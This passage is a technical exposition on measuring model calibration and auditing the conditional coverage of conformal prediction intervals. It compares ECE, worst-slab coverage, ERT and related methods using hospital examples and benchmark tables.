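The new measure's expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount the calibration gap rises and falls as the prediction increases. In the example with alternating errors, the squared ECE is 0.04. The new measure's expected value is at least 0.019 with 1,000 patients, while grouping predictions into ten bins gives only 0.0016, even when computed on the whole population. If the gap alternates over distances much shorter than the spacing between patients' predictions, the new measure misses it too, as the impossibility result implies.

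Chatterjee and Barber also tested the measure on four pretrained models that judge whether product reviews are positive. The measure was closer to the reference value of the squared ECE than binned estimates were under four rules for choosing the number of bins. However, the reference value was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews.

Small errors are hard to measure on the squared scale. With 95% confidence, the estimate of squared ECE is within √(81 ln(40)/(32n)) of its expected value for every distribution. For 1,000 patients this bound is 0.097, which is the squared ECE of a model miscalibrated by 31 percentage points at every prediction. Reducing the bound to 0.01, equivalent to 10 percentage points, takes about 93,000 patients.

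The measure also provides a test of perfect calibration that is much more sensitive than this bound. Even so, with 1,000 patients and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect the bad model from the first table slightly less than half the time. A test with two well-placed bins would almost always detect it, but the hospital would have to know where to put them.

The decision guarantee is similarly weak in small samples. Against rules with a single monotone piece, the avoidable loss is at most the square root of the sum of the measure and 16/n. With 1,000 patients, this bound is 0.126 even if the measure is zero.

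### Which measure to report

The right measure depends on the model's outputs and on how people will use them. In each case, the hospital should use test patients whose data was not used for training or recalibration.

1. **A few distinct outputs.** Report ECE, calculated separately at each output value. The 7.7-point margin for 1,000 patients applies here too, because noise again raises the estimate on average. A calibrated model with ten equally common outputs near 30% would typically show 3.6 points, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 11.
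2. **Continuous outputs and a treatment threshold.** Report the cutoff error with the same margin. To see whether the value could be due to chance, simulate outcomes using the predictions as the true risks, and recalculate the cutoff error many times.
3. **Many users with different decisions.** Report SCDL together with the grid to which users should round. The theory leaves its constants unspecified, so the hospital has to estimate the uncertainty by resampling patients, which is only approximate.
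4. **A check for miscalibration without choosing bins.** Use the ranking measure and its test. A value near zero from 1,000 patients is weak evidence of good calibration.
5. **Comparison with published results.** Report binned ECE with the number of bins, alongside the average value from the same kind of simulation as for cutoff error. An ECE of 4 points from ten bins means little if a perfectly calibrated model would show 3.6.

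These measures all miss errors that cancel out between groups given the same prediction, so the hospital should repeat the calculation within each group that matters. For the subgroup of 100 patients, the margin for ECE or cutoff error rises from 7.7 to 24 points.

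## Checking whether coverage varies across inputs

Errors that cancel between groups are also a problem for prediction sets. To audit its intervals, a hospital can apply them to new patients, wait for the outcomes and record which intervals contained them. Overall coverage is easy to check this way. If the intervals cover 900 of 1,000 new i.i.d. patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that they cover at least 88.3% of future patients. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) gives an exact bound of this kind, which holds however the sets were constructed, as long as the audited patients were not used to construct them. It is harder to tell whether coverage is 90% for everyone or, as in the two-group hospital, 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest.

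### Coverage by group

If the hospital knows which group to check, 100 new patients from that group are often enough to check its coverage. If the true coverage is 90%, the observed coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a group with 45% coverage would be easy to detect.

Checking many groups creates false alarms. Suppose the hospital divides 2,000 new patients into 20 groups of 100, and true coverage is exactly 90% in each. Observed coverage in the worst group will still average about 84%. Coverage of 80% or lower in the worst group would be real evidence of a problem, since chance alone produces it in only about 4% of such audits.

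Many papers report the coverage gap, which is the average absolute difference between the observed coverage in each group and the target. Noise inflates this measure too. In the example with 20 groups, it averages 2.4 points even though every group has the right coverage. When there are no natural groups, researchers usually form them with a clustering algorithm. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) points out that using more clusters comes closer to measuring coverage at individual inputs but leaves fewer cases in each cluster.

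Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn against two other ways to group patients, by outcome and by interval width. Even a perfect 90% interval leaves out the most extreme outcomes, so a group made up of those outcomes can have zero coverage. If every interval has the same width, grouping by width puts all patients in one group and can't show whether coverage varies.

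### Worst-slab coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed searching automatically for a badly covered group. The groups searched are slabs. A slab contains all patients for whom some weighted sum of the inputs lies between two limits, such as an age band. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a fraction δ of the cases, often 10%. Since there are infinitely many weightings, Cauchois and colleagues try 1,000 at random and find the worst limits for each.

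The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. If true coverage is 90% in every slab, each slab's observed coverage averages 90%, but the search picks out whichever slab was unluckiest. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in every slab is at most of order

√( d ln n / (δn) )

for d inputs and n cases. With five inputs, 1,000 patients and δ = 10%, this is 59 points, ignoring the constant. The actual error is usually much smaller, but Braun and colleagues confirmed in simulations with perfectly even coverage that the reported worst-slab coverage falls as the number of inputs grows.

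Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, remove this bias by finding the worst slab in a quarter of the test data and measuring its coverage in the other three quarters. With 1,000 patients and a slab containing a tenth of them, about 75 are left for the measurement, so the standard error is 3.5 points. They caution that good coverage in the chosen slab does not imply good coverage elsewhere. For example, if coverage is 45% for the youngest 5% and the oldest 5% of patients and 95% for everyone else, a slab of the youngest 10% has 70% coverage because only half of its patients are poorly covered.

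A method can also raise its worst-slab coverage by widening every interval. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) therefore reports the difference between worst-slab and average coverage. This difference is still zero, the best possible score, when the intervals are wide enough to cover every outcome.

### Predicting which patients the intervals cover

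Braun and colleagues turn the audit into an ordinary prediction problem. Let Z be 1 if a patient's interval contains the outcome and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the probability that Z = 1 at input x. If coverage is 90% at every input, nothing in a patient's record helps to predict Z. The method tests this as follows:

1. Compute Z for every patient in the audit.
2. Divide the patients at random into five parts.
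3. Leave out one part, and train a classifier h on the other four to predict Z from the inputs.
4. On the part left out, compute the average loss from always predicting 1 − α, and subtract the classifier's average loss.
5. Repeat for each part and average the results, weighting by size.

The result is an estimate of the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). The loss must be proper, which means that its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. With squared loss, predicting a number c at an input with coverage p costs p(1 − p) + (p − c)² on average. The first term is the same for every prediction, so it cancels in the comparison:

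E[(Z − (1 − α))²] − E[(Z − h(X))²] = E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²] − E[(p(X) − h(X))²].

On the right, the first term is the true violation and the second is the classifier's error. If coverage is 1 − α everywhere, the first term is zero and no classifier can have a lower average loss than the constant prediction. Any genuine improvement therefore means there is a violation. Because the second term is never negative, the improvement is a lower bound on the true violation, and a better classifier makes that bound tighter.

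Braun and colleagues recommend a version that measures the average absolute gap, E|p(X) − (1 − α)|. For each patient left out of training, it adds Z − (1 − α) if the classifier predicts coverage above the target and subtracts the same amount if the prediction is below it. The classifier therefore only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below 90%. The table gives the population values of both versions for four possible classifiers in the two-group hospital.

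| Predicted coverage in large and small group | Squared ERT | Absolute ERT |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 45% (correct) | 0.0225 | 9 points |
| 92% and 72% | 0.0144 | 9 points |
| 90% and 90% | 0 | 0 points |
| 85% and 95% | −0.0115 | −9 points |

The absolute version also splits into overcoverage and undercoverage. Each contributes 4.5 points here, because the small group's shortfall and the large group's excess are equal when weighted by group size.

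A positive result does not necessarily mean that coverage varies, for two reasons. First, the lower bound applies to the population value, and an estimate can exceed that value by chance. With 1,000 patients, the absolute version has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so an estimate of 1 point is weak evidence and an estimate of 9 points is overwhelming. Second, ERT measures distance from the target, so it is also positive if coverage is 91% for everyone. Using a single calibration set of 1,000 patients typically puts coverage off target by about this much.

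### Why an audit cannot certify even coverage

If the classifier finds no improvement, coverage may be even, or the classifier may have missed the pattern. Braun and colleagues' results include such a miss on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The absolute version found a gap of 16.5 points for one type of prediction set. But with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises overconfident predictions, the classifier did worse than the constant prediction on the same task.

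A better classifier cannot fully solve this problem when inputs never repeat, for the same reason that a hospital cannot put a useful upper limit on a continuous model's ECE. Compare a hospital where every patient has a 90% chance of being covered with one where biased coin tosses settled coverage at each input in advance. At the second hospital, coverage at each input is either 100% or zero, so the average absolute gap is

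0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points.

The audit records look the same at both hospitals, so an upper limit on the gap that is valid for every distribution can rarely be below 18 points at the first hospital, even though the true gap there is zero. A hospital can prove that coverage is uneven, but it can't prove that coverage is even without making assumptions about how coverage varies.

The hospital can, however, certify coverage in a group chosen in advance. If the intervals contain the outcomes of 90 of 100 new patients in the group, the hospital can be 95% confident that true coverage there is at least 83.6%.

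### How much different audits detect

Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight regression datasets, using intervals of constant width with a 90% coverage target. Since every classifier gives a lower bound, a higher average estimate means a more powerful audit. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the highest one for the same dataset, across all classifiers and sample sizes. The percentages are averages over all sample sizes, including small ones.

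| Classifier | Absolute ERT | Squared ERT | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, a pretrained neural network for tables | 73% | 54% | 16.0 (on a GPU) |
| CatBoost, a combination of decision trees | 70% | 49% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM, a faster combination of trees | 69% | 46% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67% | 37% | 4.4 |
| Average coverage within clusters | 34% | 11% | 0.2 |

The clusters used to compute the usual coverage gap detected only about half as much as the other classifiers when measured by the absolute version, and much less than half when measured by the squared version. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is nearly as powerful as the best classifier and much faster.

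In a second experiment, they simulated data with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the spread of the outcomes. They audited two kinds of interval with 1,500 test cases. The first had constant width and a true average gap of 9.8 points. The second used the true quantiles and so had exactly 90% coverage for all input values.

| Measure | Constant width | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
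| Squared ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap between clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

The coverage gap hardly distinguished the two, because clusters based on all eight inputs mixed patients with very different values of the first input. Worst-slab coverage wrongly suggested a serious failure in the intervals with exact coverage, and this estimate was still too low with 50,000 cases. In a harder test, coverage dropped sharply in ten narrow bands, each containing 2% of cases. LightGBM followed these drops with 3,000 cases.

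### A benchmark of conformal methods

Braun and colleagues then used ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 datasets, with a 90% coverage target and ten random splits of each dataset. The figures below are averages of their published results for five of the methods, taken over the six datasets with a single numerical outcome.

| Method | Absolute ERT | Worst-slab coverage | Size relative to constant width |
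|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 7.2 points | 71% | 1.00 |
| Errors divided by their predicted spread | 2.8 points | 82% | 0.99 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 5.4 points | 77% | 0.97 |
| Sets trained to be as small as possible | 5.7 points | 73% | 0.93 |
| Scores compared with simulated outcomes at the same input | 3.7 points | 81% | 1.29 |

The method that minimised set size left coverage more uneven than most, and the last method achieved more even coverage with much larger sets. But small sets and even coverage do not always conflict. Dividing errors by their predicted spread gave the most even coverage of these five methods with almost no increase in average set size.

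The other six datasets each had two or more outcomes to predict together. The lowest gap any method achieved on each of these datasets ranged from 0.6 points on taxi data to 6.9 points on a dataset with eight outcomes. All these figures are lower bounds, so a ranking of methods is reliable only if the classifier detects a similar share of each method's violations.

The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two methods. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, sets based on each label's predicted probability had an absolute gap of 0.7 points, compared with 4.1 for sets based on cumulative probabilities. Under logarithmic loss, however, the cumulative sets did better. Braun and colleagues attribute the reversal to empty sets, which never cover the outcome. The first method produced more of them, and logarithmic loss gives such extreme failures more weight.

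### Coverage variance

Colombo proposes measuring how much coverage varies around its own average, instead of how far it is from the target. A calibration set that gives 91% coverage to everyone therefore adds nothing to the measure. For each patient, the method finds the nearest neighbours in a separate set of labelled cases and calculates the proportion whose intervals covered the outcome. The estimate is the variance of these proportions across patients. The number of neighbours is the natural logarithm of the number of cases, rounded down, which is only six for 1,000 cases.

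Colombo compared four methods on four datasets with a 95% target. Each entry gives average coverage and then the estimated variance.

| Method | Crime rates | Aircraft wing noise | Forest types | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 95.2%; 0.009 | 95.1%; 0.013 | 94.5%; 0.010 | 94.7%; 0.007 |
| Quantile regression, or adaptive sets for classification | 95.8%; 0.007 | 94.7%; 0.015 | 94.7%; 0.008 | 94.9%; 0.007 |
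| Errors divided by their predicted spread | 94.7%; 0.009 | 95.3%; 0.012 | 94.8%; 0.009 | 94.7%; 0.007 |
| Locally weighted | 93.9%; 0.010 | 94.1%; 0.013 | 93.8%; 0.009 | 93.0%; 0.008 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. On the crime and wing-noise data, the estimates varied between random splits by 0.003 to 0.006, which is as large as most differences between methods. Sampling noise can also explain most of the variance. An eighth of either dataset gives five neighbours per patient, and even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, proportions based on five cases would have a variance of about 0.95 × 0.05/5 = 0.0095. The crime data figures are all close to this. Unlike ERT, the raw variance is therefore not a lower bound on unevenness, and the hospital would need to subtract the noise or use many more neighbours.

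Colombo also uses the estimated variance in the Cantelli bound on coverage at individual inputs. This requires a known limit e on the error of the estimated coverage at every input. The variance in the bound then increases by 2e + e² + 3t, where t allows for sampling error. For 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, 3t alone is 0.13, which exceeds 0.09, the largest variance possible at 90% coverage. The bound is therefore uninformative at this sample size even if e is zero. No finite sample can guarantee a value for e without further assumptions.

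### Choosing a method by its estimated coverage

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, use estimated coverage to choose between conformal methods. They build each candidate's prediction sets from half of the data and label the cases in the other half as covered or not. A classifier then estimates coverage at each input, and isotonic regression recalibrates its predictions. The Conditional Validity Index is the average absolute difference between these estimates and the target coverage. It can be separated into undercoverage and overcoverage. They repeat this for five random splits, select the method with the lowest average index and retrain it on all the data. They also keep the classifiers, so the hospital can give each new patient an estimate of how likely their interval is to contain the outcome.

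The index and the absolute version of ERT have the same target, but the index treats the classifier's estimates as the true coverage. If coverage is 90% everywhere but the estimates are off by 3 points on average, the index is 3 points, while ERT would be close to zero. If the classifier predicts 90% for every input, the index is zero no matter how uneven coverage is.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the index approaches the true average gap, and that the procedure eventually selects the better of two methods. Both results assume that the classifier's largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero as the data grow, and that the coverage function converges. The first assumption cannot hold for every distribution, as the example of two hospitals with identical audit records shows. The lower bound from ERT needs neither assumption, because its population value can't exceed the true violation,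 even if the classifier is poor.

Zhou and colleagues argue that coverage can still be easy to learn in practice. In one simulation with 200 inputs, the average outcome depended on all of them, but coverage varied mainly with one. A smooth curve fitted on that input with 500 audit cases closely followed the true coverage. The test is optimistic because an auditor would not usually know in advance which input matters.

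They also ranked nine methods in four kinds of simulated data, using 2,000 cases each time. The rank correlation with the true order, weighted toward the top places, was between 0.78 and 0.90. Logistic regression was a poor choice of classifier when coverage varied in a complicated way. Zhou and colleagues suggest using at least about 800 cases for standard regression problems.

On nine real datasets, the classifiers' estimates were well calibrated, usually with an ECE below 1 point. But this is limited evidence that they are accurate at individual inputs, because always forecasting the average coverage would also be calibrated. A dataset of hourly bicycle rentals gives more useful evidence. Constant-width intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes overall but too few during the rush hours, and the estimates broadly matched the observed coverage hour by hour. Conformalised quantile regression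 reduced this undercoverage and had the lowest index of the three methods compared.

A hospital that changes its intervals in response to an audit should check the new intervals on different patients, because the audited patients' data influenced the change.
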